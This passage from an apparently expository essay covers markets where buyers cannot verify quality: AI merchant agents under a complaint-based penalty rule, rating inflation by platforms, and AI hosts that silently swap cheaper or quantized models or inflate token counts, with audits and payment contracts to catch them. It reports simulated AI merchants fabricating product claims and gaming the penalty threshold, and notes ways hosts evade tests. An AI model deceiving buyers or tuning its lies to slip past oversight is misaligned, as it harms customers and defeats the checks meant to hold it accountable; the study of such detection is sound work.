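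Yang and colleagues tried this second strategy by telling AI merchants that the band existed, but not how wide it was. The merchants overshot badly, with fabrication rates of 0.47 to 0.77, and their ratings collapsed. Consumer harm was still between 0.24 and 0.35, about the same as under two of the older reputation rules. Their overshooting is weak evidence that the band is safe, because a firm with thousands of listings could estimate the limit from its own complaint records and use an ordinary program to adjust the number of false claims.

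### What the platform has to know

To set τ, the platform must estimate how often satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues use a low percentile of all merchants' complaint rates, assuming that nearly honest merchants are the largest group. Suppose the platform uses the 25th percentile, but only a fifth of merchants are honest. Honest merchants have a complaint rate of 0.05, and the others have a rate of 0.20. The estimate is then 0.20, and with the same 50% margin τ becomes 0.30, so the dishonest merchants receive no penalty.

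This could well happen in the market that Yang and colleagues describe, where merchants running on common AI models fabricate most of what they add. They suggest using a lower percentile when more merchants lie, or using the rate of mistaken complaints instead if the platform knows it. But choosing the right percentile requires knowing roughly how many merchants lie, which the platform can't see.

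Existing marketplaces face a similar choice. On its British site, eBay compares each seller's rate of missing and misdescribed items with the rates of similar sellers. Only sellers rated "Very High" may face higher fees or other limits. In Australia, eBay's *Service metrics policy* added a higher fee from August 2026 for sellers who stay at that level for misdescribed items. Under this kind of comparison, no seller stands out if all similar sellers exaggerate equally. Amazon's *Order defect rate* policy instead sets a fixed limit, requiring that fewer than 1% of orders over 60 days lead to negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a card chargeback. A fixed limit doesn't rise when everyone gets worse, but it makes no allowance for products that often disappoint for innocent reasons.

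Setting the slope requires even more knowledge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the platform can't work out from complaints how much less often buyers complain about trusted merchants, and they assume this decline instead. Field evidence supports its direction. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) studied eBay sellers who had received a negative rating that the buyer later confirmed was a mistake. While the mistaken rating stood, the share of negative ratings from other buyers rose from about 3.0% to 4.5%. A clean record therefore seems to discourage complaints. The estimate is imprecise, though, and a platform can't determine from the effect of one bad rating whether λ should be 3.6 or 1.

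Many unhappy buyers never complain. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, notes that over 99% of feedback on eBay is positive, while Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers were satisfied in only 78.9% of transactions. Their estimate comes from a period when sellers could retaliate with bad ratings, so the gap may be smaller now. But if the chance of a complaint is close to what these figures imply, a five-star merchant could invent every claim and stay inside the band.

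Complaints are weakest against claims about credence properties, which buyers can't check even after delivery. A buyer will discover that a jacket isn't waterproof, but probably not that its cotton isn't organic. Yang and colleagues describe product attributes as credence properties, yet their simulation gives misled buyers a good chance of noticing. They accept that CARP fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. They call this a narrow case, but it is the normal one for credence goods. A merchant that learned from its complaints might stop lying about waterproofing and lie about organic cotton instead.

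### A platform that profits from generous ratings

CARP is designed for a platform that wants to maximise consumer welfare. A commercial platform usually earns a commission on every sale, including sales by dishonest merchants. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, examine what such a platform would do with its ratings.

In their model, good sellers deliver and bad sellers take the money and deliver nothing. The platform labels a good seller "good" with probability α and a bad seller "good" with probability β. An honest sale gives buyer and seller a benefit of v each, where v is below 1. A dishonest sale gives the seller 1 and costs the buyer 1. Buyers know how reliable the labels are and buy when they expect to gain. Sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more, and in the long run the share of good sellers settles at

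(1 − β)/[v(1 − α) + (1 − β)].

Suppose v = 0.85, the commission is 0.45 and the platform recognises 80% of good sellers. The table compares two values of β.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sellers | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Visits that end in a sale | 84.7% | 86.2% |
| Buyer's average gain per visit | 0.53 | 0.38 |

With the less accurate labels, the platform's revenue rises by 1.7% and buyers lose 28% of their gains. The platform can't make the labels much less accurate than this, because above β = 0.58 bad sellers earn more than good ones, the good ones disappear and buyers stop buying.

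If accuracy cost nothing, the platform would do best by recognising every good seller, and it would then gain nothing from flattering bad ones. When accuracy is expensive, some good sellers go unrecognised, and the platform can even profit from spending money to make bad sellers look better. A platform that sets its own commission has less reason to do this, because it tends to choose a high commission, which good sellers can afford only if accurate labels bring them enough extra business. The accuracy benefits buyers at the sellers' expense.

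The model has only one platform, and its labels keep no record of a seller's past conduct. Evidence from real platforms is mixed. In *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, a platform changed how it displayed ratings in one neighbourhood, which inflated them, and purchases rose. But Nosko and Tadelis gave better sellers more prominence in an experiment on eBay, and argue that platforms can benefit from doing so. A buyer cheated by one seller may leave the platform altogether, which hurts every other seller and reduces the platform's future commissions.

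This creates a second moral hazard, because buyers can't observe how carefully the platform rates its merchants. CARP lets the platform choose three numbers, c, τ and λ, and a platform that wants more sales can use any of them to weaken the penalty. If it sets τ at four times the rate of mistaken complaints instead of one and a half times, the band widens to 0.20 and the dishonest merchant in the earlier example receives no penalty. The platform could say this protects honest merchants from bad luck with complaints, and outsiders who don't know the true rate of mistakes would find it hard to object. The platform also has a reason to reduce the slope, because it penalizes highly rated merchants most, and they are likely to bring in the most commission.

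Publishing the three numbers would expose an overly generous platform, but it would also show merchants how much they can lie without penalty. An outside auditor could instead buy a sample of products from highly rated merchants and test the claims. The auditor would then have to establish the truth for that sample, at a cost that CARP was meant to avoid.

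## Companies that host AI models: silent substitution and inflated bills

An auditor can check whether a company is running the AI model it advertises by ordering a few hundred very short answers and comparing them with answers from the genuine model. This can cost less than five cents, whereas checking a merchant's claims about a jacket requires buying the jacket. The low cost has let researchers test services that real clients pay for, as well as simulated ones.

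Clients reach AI models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Some developers, such as OpenAI, run their own models. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, and many companies compete to do so. Resellers pass requests on to models that other companies run. The client names a model, sends text, and gets back an answer and a bill, but can't see which model ran or how many tokens it produced. People at the company normally decide which model to run and how many tokens to bill for, so clients can lose money without any AI agent deciding to cheat them.

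### Two ways to cheat a client

The first temptation is to substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer is paying for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A reseller that charges for Sol but sends the request to Luna saves $9.50 per million output tokens.

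A host can also run the right model at lower numerical precision, storing the model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This is called quantization, and it saves memory and computation but can make the answers worse. Quantization is a normal engineering choice, but using it without disclosing it is a form of substitution.

The second temptation is token misreporting. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a client who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider claims that the model produced four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charges twice as much. The client gets the same word either way and can't tell which tokens the model produced.

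The provider's profit on an answer is

price of the tokens reported − cost of the tokens generated − cost of misreporting.

Misreporting raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Competition can make the problem worse. A dishonest provider could charge half its rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens. It would earn the same amount per answer but attract more clients because its advertised price is lower.

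In the credence-goods market, substitution would count as undertreatment and misreporting as overcharging. A client may eventually notice poor answers, but nothing in them shows that the bill is too high. The bill is even harder to check when a model reasons at length before it answers. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, note that some providers charge for this reasoning but hide it, so the client can't read the text it is paying for.

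Velasco and colleagues show that misreporting would be profitable, but they did not catch any provider doing it. The field evidence is about substitution and other changes to the answers.

### What per-token and flat prices reward

Suppose a normal answer has 1,000 tokens and costs the provider 6 to generate. The client pays either 10 per 1,000 tokens or a flat 10 per answer. The table gives the provider's profit on one answer.

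| What the provider does | Price per token | Flat price |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the normal answer | 4 | 4 |
| Makes the answer 1,500 tokens long | 6 | 1 |
| Makes the answer 500 tokens long | 2 | 7 |
| Generates 1,000 tokens but reports 1,500 | 9 | 4 |
| Uses a model that costs 1 per 1,000 tokens | 9 | 9 |

A price per token rewards long answers and inflated counts. A flat price makes misreporting token counts pointless but rewards short answers and less reasoning, which can hurt quality on hard questions. Subscriptions work like the flat price, because an extra answer brings in no extra money. Substituting a cheaper model is equally profitable under either price, so changing the unit of payment can't prevent it.

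### The first large test, in 2024

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) tested commercial hosts of four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the models' files, so the researchers could run genuine copies and compare their answers with the hosts'.

In the main version of the test, they sent 25 prompts to the host and to the genuine model and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They then took pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same character. If the host runs the genuine model, its answers should resemble the genuine answers as closely as the genuine answers resemble each other. The test statistic is

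similarity within the host's answers + similarity within the genuine answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups.

This is zero on average if both groups come from the same model. To find out how large it could get by chance, the researchers repeatedly drew both groups from the genuine model. They ran the test ten times per endpoint (one model as offered by one company) and failed the endpoint if at least half of the tests found a difference. They allowed for ordinary engineering choices by accepting a match with either the full-precision model or its 16-bit version.

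Of 31 endpoints at nine companies, 11 failed. Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon Bedrock on three of four, while every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a company runs a model at full precision. In simulations with Llama-3.1 8B, the test always detected a 4-bit version but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. Together AI passed even though it had publicly said that it used quantization.

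Failing the test doesn't prove substitution either. Perplexity's answers to the same prompt were less varied than the genuine model's, which a different randomness setting could explain. The difference was large, though. On one task, the answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the genuine model's about as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

### Resellers in 2025

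*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found stronger signs of substitution among unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to clients in countries where the developers don't offer it. The researchers identified 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular services.

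Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used a program called LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and identifies the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model on sale. Two resellers' GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and two resellers' DeepSeek-Reasoner looked like DeepSeek's cheaper-to-run version without reasoning. When the researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions.

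Some of the 11 mismatches are hard to explain as cost-cutting. In four cases, LLMmap matched the endpoint to a newer or larger model than the client had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The two endpoints matched to GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test, and a model that small should have done much worse. LLMmap may have misidentified the model, or the resellers may have used several models.

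Resellers could also supply the right model but deliver poor results. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. Under per-token pricing, this would increase their profit only if they were losing money on each token or not billing for the reasoning, because otherwise it would cut revenue by at least as much as costs. The three resellers' results were nearly identical, which could also mean that they shared a supplier or made the same mistake.

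Clients couldn't rely on paying more to protect themselves. Across the 24 endpoints, price had no clear relation to the loss of accuracy, although a sample this small could easily hide one.

### Hosts in 2026

Differences between ordinary hosts of the same model were still common in 2026. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints that served the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, differed by up to 9.5 percentage points. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) found a detectable difference in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. They attribute these differences to quantization and to variations in the low-level code that runs the models.

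These figures aren't comparable with the 11 out of 31 from 2024. Gao and colleagues compared each host with a genuine copy of the model. A difference between two hosts doesn't show which of them departed from the original, and a sensitive test can detect differences too small to matter to a client. So we can't tell from these studies whether substitution has become more common.

### Saving money or making mistakes

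Moonshot, the Chinese lab that develops the open-weight Kimi models, investigated why its models seemed to perform worse when other companies hosted them. Users of Kimi K2 Thinking had reported unexpectedly low benchmark scores. According to *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), a significant portion of these cases came from misused decoding parameters, the settings that control how randomly a model picks its next token. Moonshot fixed the settings in its own API, then tested several hosts and found widespread differences from its official service. It doesn't say how many hosts it tested or how large the differences were.

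Moonshot released its tests as the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The first step checks whether a host applies the required settings. Later steps test reading images, calling software tools correctly and solving long mathematics problems. The long problems can expose quantization and memory faults that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models, helps fix faults in the software they use and plans a public leaderboard. Because Moonshot's own paid service competes with these hosts, outsiders should be able to repeat its measurements. They can repeat most of them with the published tests.

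Other measurements confirm that honest hosts can get poor results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on different serving software. Llama 3.1 8B scored ten percentage points lower on school mathematics problems with Ollama, a popular program, than with the reference software. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found hosts whose systems reported success but returned an error message instead of an answer. Testers' mistakes can also produce poor results. In an early run for *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), the researchers set the limit on answer length too low, which cut off the reasoning and made a strong model look badly degraded.

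Testers can rarely tell from a host's answers alone why they differ from those of the original model. If the answers match an 8-bit version, the host's managers may have decided to save money, or an engineer may have kept a default setting without noticing. Internal records would be better evidence. So would the host's reaction when someone reports the fault, because a host that had made a mistake would have little reason not to correct it.

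Carelessness can also be a form of moral hazard. Checking a service takes staff time and, for Moonshot's full set of tests, about 240 processor-hours, and clients can't see whether a host did it. A host that skips the check saves money at its clients' expense, even if it never intended to run a worse model. A rule that made hosts refund clients whenever the service differed from what they promised would give both careless and dishonest hosts a reason to test. Like the liability rule in the credence-goods experiments, it would not require anyone to prove a motive.

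### Comparing answers with the genuine model

The statistical tests have become cheaper since 2024. Miao and colleagues give a model simple prompts with a fixed set of possible answers, such as a request to pick a random number, letter or colour. Models differ in how often they give each answer. One might pick 7 in 60% of its answers and another in 24%. An auditor who asks 50 times can tell these two apart with near certainty.

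In the full test, an auditor asks five questions 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often each answer occurs with its frequency in 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model. The auditor then combines the five results, giving the most weight to the questions with the clearest differences, because two models may differ on only some of the questions.

Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 to collect the stored answers. The auditor needs only the host's answers and a source of genuine answers, such as the developer's own API.

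The test has a false-alarm rate of about 5%. If audits are monthly and independent, an honest host has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year. Accusing a host only after it fails two tests in a row would cut false alarms to about 0.25% per pair of tests and still catch nearly all complete substitutions.

Miao and colleagues found that small changes to a model's configuration made some genuine models fail their test. Repeating the test doesn't help in these cases, because the configuration will be the same next time. The test can't distinguish a changed configuration from a substituted model, so a failure is a reason to investigate the host but doesn't prove substitution.

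Hosts that cheat on only some requests are harder to catch. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated hosts that sent 30% of requests to a substitute. Their test caught 85% of these hosts on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but only for pairs of models that it could distinguish well. The number of questions needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests the host diverts, so catching a host that diverts 3% would take about ten times as many. Determined hosts can also evade tests of this kind, so a pass doesn't prove that ordinary clients get the genuine model.

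### Charging by the character

Velasco and colleagues propose a simpler remedy for token misreporting, which is to charge for characters instead of tokens. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it into tokens, so the price is the same and the provider gains nothing by misreporting the split.

They also prove that, among prices that add up a fixed amount for each token, only this kind works. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the provider could gain by reporting the more expensive one, so every way must cost the same. One way is to split the text into single characters, so the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

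A provider can switch to charging per character by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and one token for every four characters, the new price is $2.50 per million characters. The provider keeps its average profit, but the profit on individual answers now varies. In an experiment with a small Llama model, a provider with an average margin of 20% made money on 92.4% of answers. The losses came mainly from answers with few characters per token, which are common in languages other than English. The proof still holds if different characters have different prices, so a provider could charge more for scripts that need more tokens.

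A client can check the bill by counting characters. This takes almost no effort, needs no auditor and can't produce false alarms. It doesn't work for hidden reasoning, because the client can't see those characters. The provider can also still pad its answers or use a cheaper model. Preventing this would require another measure, such as tying payment to measured quality.

### Auditing the number of tokens

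If providers keep charging by the token, someone has to check their counts. It helps to ask providers to publish the probability the model gave each token, because a strange way of splitting a word then looks implausible. But Velasco and colleagues found that a provider could still overcharge for answers from a small Llama model by up to 11.2% without reporting an implausible token. With settings that allowed the model fewer unlikely tokens, the figure fell to 1.8% or 0.28%.

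Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed an audit that adds up evidence over many answers. For each answer, the auditor takes the number of tokens reported and subtracts the number that the model would use on average to write the same text. Call this difference E. An honest provider will sometimes be above the average and sometimes below it, so E averages zero. A provider that inflates its counts has a positive average. The auditor starts with a score M of 1 and updates it after each answer:

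new M = M × (1 + λE),

where λ sets how strongly each answer counts. The provider fails the audit if M ever exceeds 20. For an honest provider, M has no tendency to rise, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the audit lasts.

In the experiments with the small Llama model, λ was 0.07. If a provider adds two tokens to every answer, M grows by about 14% each time and passes 20 after 23 answers. With one extra token per answer, it takes 45 answers. Chance variation makes real audits less regular, but the researchers caught their simulated cheating providers within about 70 answers. No honest provider failed any of its 150 audits. The audit also works on old bills, so a provider can't escape detection by becoming honest once an audit begins.

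The auditor must be able to see the model's probabilities for each token. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, but the developer of a secret model has to grant access, perhaps because a regulator demands it. The auditor also has to run extra calculations on the model for about seven alternative ways of splitting each answer. The cost should be modest for short answers, though the researchers don't estimate it.

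A provider that inflates its counts only slightly takes longer to catch but also gains less. The audit compares the reported count with the normal count for the text the client received, so it doesn't detect padding in the text itself.

### Making the provider prove its work

*IMMACULATE*, the system that Guo and colleagues developed, requires more cooperation from the provider but can check a secret model without revealing it. It relies on verifiable computation, a family of methods that let one party prove it carried out a calculation correctly without disclosing the private data it used. The audit has four steps:

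1. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its full-precision model, which prevents it from switching to another model later.
2. For every answer, it records the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens and sends the client a fingerprint of this record.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other client's. After receiving an answer, the auditor asks for proof.
4. The provider recalculates the answer with the full-precision model and proves how far the recorded scores were from the correct ones.

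Small differences between the original and recalculated scores are normal, because the hardware may round numbers differently each time. The recalculation uses the same tokens as the original answer, so a tiny rounding difference can't lead it to different text. Large differences are more common at lower precision, and much more common with a different model. With LLaMA3-70B, the scores were far from the correct ones at 0.017% of the tokens under normal 16-bit precision, 1.7% under 8-bit precision and 11% when a smaller model replaced it.

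Auditing a single request usually doesn't reveal quantization. Guo and colleagues detected 8-bit precision in 1.3% to 10.3% of requests, depending on the model and task, and a smaller model in at least 42%. They estimate that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, though they extrapolated this from a few thousand requests. They propose auditing about 3,000 requests a day and failing any provider with four or more detections. If a provider quantizes 10% of its requests and each has a 1% chance of detection, it fails on about 35% of days and will almost certainly fail within a month.

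This depends heavily on Guo and colleagues' assumption that the provider quantizes at least 10% of requests. A provider that quantizes only 1% would have less than a 1% chance of failing in a month. It would save little overall, but it could still do serious harm by quantizing the requests of clients with the most at stake.

The system slowed the ordinary service by 1% or less, but each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as a normal answer. Proofs for 3,000 audits a day would take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million normal answers. This is negligible for a company that serves a billion requests a day. A small host with 100,000 requests a day would spend at least 12 times as much computing time on proofs as on its clients, although the proofs ran on cheaper processors. A small host needs as many audits as a large one, so the system suits large firms best.

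Guo and colleagues describe *IMMACULATE* as working without trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside a secure enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor. Clients would have to trust that hardware unless the provider used purely mathematical proofs, which are much slower. The researchers also argue that the system would catch inflated token counts, but they tested only substitution and quantization. If the model is secret, its fingerprint shows only that the provider keeps using the model it registered, so outsiders still have to trust that this is the model it advertised.

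### Who has a name to lose

Cheap tests can make reputation effective for a host that expects to stay in business. Suppose it earns 10 a month honestly or 30 by cheating, and clients leave for good once a test exposes it. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, honest business is worth 10/0.05 = 200. If the chance of exposure each month is q, cheating is worth

30/[1 − 0.95 × (1 − q)].

This is below 200 when q is above about 10.5%. A monthly test costing a few cents could easily raise q above that level against complete substitution, as long as someone runs it and clients act on the result.

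A reseller that may soon close is harder to deter. With a discount factor of 0.7, honest business is worth only 33, so the monthly chance of exposure has to be at least 86%. Many resellers seem to be in this position. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified 17 resellers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 closed before the study was finished. Owners can also return under another name, so a bad rating does them little harm unless they have put up a deposit that they lose if they fail an audit.

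Large firms have more to lose, but their size does not guarantee honesty. Amazon and Perplexity had the most failed endpoints in the 2024 tests, whatever the cause. Velasco and colleagues point out that well-known companies in other industries have cheated when the gains were large enough, for example by falsifying car emissions data.

Reputation works less well when the client doesn't know which host did the job. Routing services offer models from many hosts through one connection and may choose the host themselves, or switch to another if the first is unavailable. To compare hosts, *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* had to tie every request to a named host and turn off this switching. A client who leaves the choice to the router may get hosts of varying quality from day to day. After a poor answer, the client may blame the model or the router, so the host keeps its business.

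The router could solve this by naming the host with every answer and dropping hosts that fail tests. It has a reputation to protect, but it may also earn a commission on the bad host's sales. The model's developer has a clearer interest in identifying the bad host, because clients who can't tell a weak model from a badly run one may stop using the model. Moonshot gives this as its reason for testing other companies' services.

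## Paying for measured quality when the client can leave at any time

A client cares which model a provider runs mainly because a cheaper model gives worse answers. If the client can score the answers, it can pay for quality directly and leave the choice of model to the provider. But scores depend partly on luck, because a good model sometimes fails and a cheap one often succeeds. The client therefore needs a contract (a payment rule both sides accept in advance) under which the good model earns the provider more on average.

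Most AI services also have no set end, because clients can cancel subscriptions or stop sending requests at any time. A payment rule that works for exactly ten tasks may reward the wrong behaviour if the client might leave after one.

### Why a good payment rule resembles a statistical test

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) works out the best payment rules for a fixed amount of work. Without such rules, a provider can save money by running a cheaper model than it promised. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fixed 61% of a set of 50 software bugs at a cost of $27.03 per bug. The same agent running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 50% at $8.05 per bug. A provider that promises Opus but runs Sonnet therefore saves $18.98 per bug.

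Suppose the client pays only for a successful fix. Opus raises the chance of payment by 11 percentage points, so it is at least as profitable as Sonnet when

payment × (0.61 − 0.50) ≥ 27.03 − 8.05, so payment ≥ $172.55.

An honest provider then earns an average of $105 per task, almost four times its cost. The price has to be this high because one success is weak evidence of which model did the work.

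The client is in effect running a statistical test for the promised model. The test makes two kinds of error: it pays for Sonnet's work 50% of the time and refuses to pay for Opus's work 39% of the time. Saig and colleagues prove that the smallest workable budget, meaning the most the client might have to pay, is

budget = provider's saving ÷ (1 − rate of wrong payments − rate of wrong refusals).

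Here the formula gives 18.98 ÷ (1 − 0.50 − 0.39), or $172.55 again. It also holds for scores with many levels and for providers with several cheaper models. The client chooses the test with the lowest combined error rate against the cheaper model that is hardest to tell apart from the promised one, then pays the test's verdict times the budget. A client that wants to minimize the average payment rather than the maximum needs the test with the smallest ratio of wrong payments to correct ones.

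Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models. Beginners' coding exercises required higher payments than a harder set because the models' success rates were closer together on the easier exercises. For conversations, where GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, the rule with the smallest budget paid nothing for the lowest score, a basic amount for the middle scores and a bonus for the highest.

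### Two rules that fail when the client can leave

All these calculations assume that both sides know how much work there will be. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that two natural rules fail without this assumption.

Payment per success fails if the client leaves as soon as a task succeeds. For example, a client might need only one proof of a theorem. The provider then receives exactly one payment, whichever model it uses.

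| | Opus 4.1 | 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 61% | 50% |
| Cost per attempt | $27.03 | $8.05 |
| Average attempts until the first success | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Average cost per success | $44.31 | $16.10 |

The provider is $28.21 better off using Sonnet, and a larger payment doesn't change this because it adds the same amount whichever model the provider uses. In general, the provider does better with the cheaper model whenever the ratio of the costs (here 3.36) is larger than the ratio of the success rates (here 1.22).

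The client may not mind waiting 2 attempts on average for a success instead of 1.64. If failed attempts do it no harm, Sonnet is the sensible choice and could even allow a lower price. The substitution does harm when delays are expensive, or when the check for success misses errors that the cheaper model makes more often.

The other rule is all-or-nothing pay, in which the provider receives a large sum only if every task succeeds. This suits a fixed amount of work because a perfect record is the strongest evidence that the provider ran the better model. For two tasks, the client would pay an average of $116 in total, compared with $210 under payment per success. But a client that can leave at any time can exploit the provider by leaving after the first failure and paying nothing, even for the tasks that succeeded. Before the client leaves, the provider spends an average of $69.31 if it runs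 Opus and $16.10 if it runs Sonnet.

Limiting the length of the contract doesn't solve the problem. Velasevic and colleagues give an example with at most two tasks, in which the good model succeeds 75% of the time at a cost of 1 per task and the cheap one succeeds 25% of the time at no cost. The best all-or-nothing rule pays 2 for a success if the client stops after one task, and 4 after two tasks if both succeed. If the client leaves after a success on the first task but stays for the second after a failure, the provider earns an average of 0.25 with the good model and 0.50 with the cheap one.

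### Paying according to the evidence so far

The solution is to keep a running score of the evidence and base the payment on that score whenever the client leaves. The score is a likelihood ratio, M, which compares how probable the results would be under each model:

M = probability of these results from the cheap model ÷ probability of these results from the promised model.

M starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50/0.61, or about 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39, or about 1.28. Velasevic and colleagues prove that the rule with the smallest budget pays a fixed sum B if M is at most 1 when the client leaves, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the contract covers at most three tasks and the results are a success, then a failure, then a success.

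| Result | M after the result | Payment if the client leaves now |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.82 | $394 |
| Failure | 1.05 | Nothing |
| Success | 0.86 | $394 |

To find B, consider every rule the client might follow for leaving. For each one, calculate

extra cost of the promised model ÷ extra chance of payment that it brings,

and take the highest value. If the client always stays for three tasks, Opus costs $56.94 more than Sonnet and raises the chance of payment from 50% to 66.2%, so B would be $351. Now suppose the client leaves after two tasks if one succeeded and one failed, and otherwise stays for the third. Opus costs $48.10 more and raises the chance of payment from 25% to 37.2%, so B has to be $394. No other exit rule requires more. The freedom to leave therefore raises the budget by 12% in this example.

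Velasevic and colleagues call the extra budget the price of robustness. They calculated it for the same two models over contracts of up to 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks. It was larger for longer contracts, which give clients more ways to leave. In a synthetic example with ten tasks, the most damaging exit rule was also to leave when M was close to 1, where the results are the weakest evidence of which model did the work.

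Checking every exit rule quickly becomes impossible as the number of tasks grows. Three tasks allow 25 rules, and six allow more than 200 billion. The researchers instead start from the last possible task and work backwards, comparing the consequences of leaving at each point with the worst that could follow from staying. When each task either succeeds or fails, only the number of successes and failures matters, so doubling the number of tasks roughly quadruples the calculation time.

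### Protection for an honest provider

If the provider uses the promised model, M averages 1 no matter when the client leaves. This makes M an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the provider is honest. Like the score in Velasco and colleagues' audit of token counts, M is therefore unlikely ever to become very large with an honest provider, even if the client waits for a run of bad luck before leaving.

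However, the cheapest contract sets its threshold at 1, where this property gives no protection. In the three-task example, an honest provider goes unpaid 34% of the time if the client stays to the end, and 63% of the time if the client leaves as soon as M exceeds 1. The $394 more than covers these losses on average, but a small firm might not survive a run of unpaid jobs. With a higher threshold, the client would pay both honest and dishonest providers more often, so the budget would have to rise to keep the better model more profitable.

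The rule also makes some clients pay more than necessary. A client that leaves after one success pays $394, the same as a client that stays for three tasks, although $173 would have been enough under a contract that covered only one task. This happens because Velasevic and colleagues minimise the largest possible payment. When they instead minimised the average payment under the worst exit rule, the best contract in a small synthetic example had payments that varied with the history, and it no longer resembled a simple test.

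### A provider that switches midway

The theorem covers a provider that chooses at the start between two ways of working, such as always using Opus and always using Sonnet. A provider that can see the results as they come in has other options.

After two successes, M is 0.67. Even a failure on the third task would raise it only to 0.86, so the provider is certain to get its $394. After two failures, M is 1.64, and a success would lower it only to 1.35, so the provider is certain to get nothing. In both cases, it can use Sonnet for the third task and save $18.98 without affecting its payment. If the client always stays for three tasks, one of these cases arises 52% of the time, and the provider gains an average of about $10 compared with using Opus throughout.

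A longer contract has the same weakness near its end whenever M is far from 1. The client could hide the scores until leaving, but a provider that fixes software can usually learn them by running the tests itself.

Some contracts also deter alternatives they weren't designed to deter. Velasevic and colleagues designed a 25-task contract to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than Sonnet 3.7, and found that it also made Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than every other Claude model on the leaderboard. But in a synthetic example, a contract that deterred one cheap model failed to deter some models that were less accurate and more expensive to run than that one. This can happen because using a worse model can change when the client leaves, which changes the provider's total costs.

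These tests are calculations from benchmark results. No provider has responded to such a contract, so the tests show only what a profit-maximising firm would do if the inputs were right. The inputs are also uncertain. With 50 bugs, the 11-point gap between Opus and Sonnet has a standard error of roughly 10 points if the two results are independent. If the true gap were 5 points, the payment for a single task would have to be $380 instead of $173, and a provider paid $173 would earn more by using Sonnet.

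### Choosing the model and the effort together

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the provider choose how long a model works as well as which model to run. They study a linear contract, in which the provider receives a fixed share of the value of its work. The client sees the accuracy of the result but not the model or the number of tokens. In their model, accuracy rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

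accuracy = A × (1 − e^(−kx)),

where A is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k is how fast it gets there and x is the number of tokens. If one point of accuracy is worth 1 to the client and each token costs c, the provider's profit is

share × accuracy − c × x.

The provider adds tokens until the next one would cost more than the provider's share of the improvement. If the share is below c/(A × k), even the first token loses money, so the provider does nothing. As the share rises above this level, the provider uses more tokens and may eventually switch to the better model.

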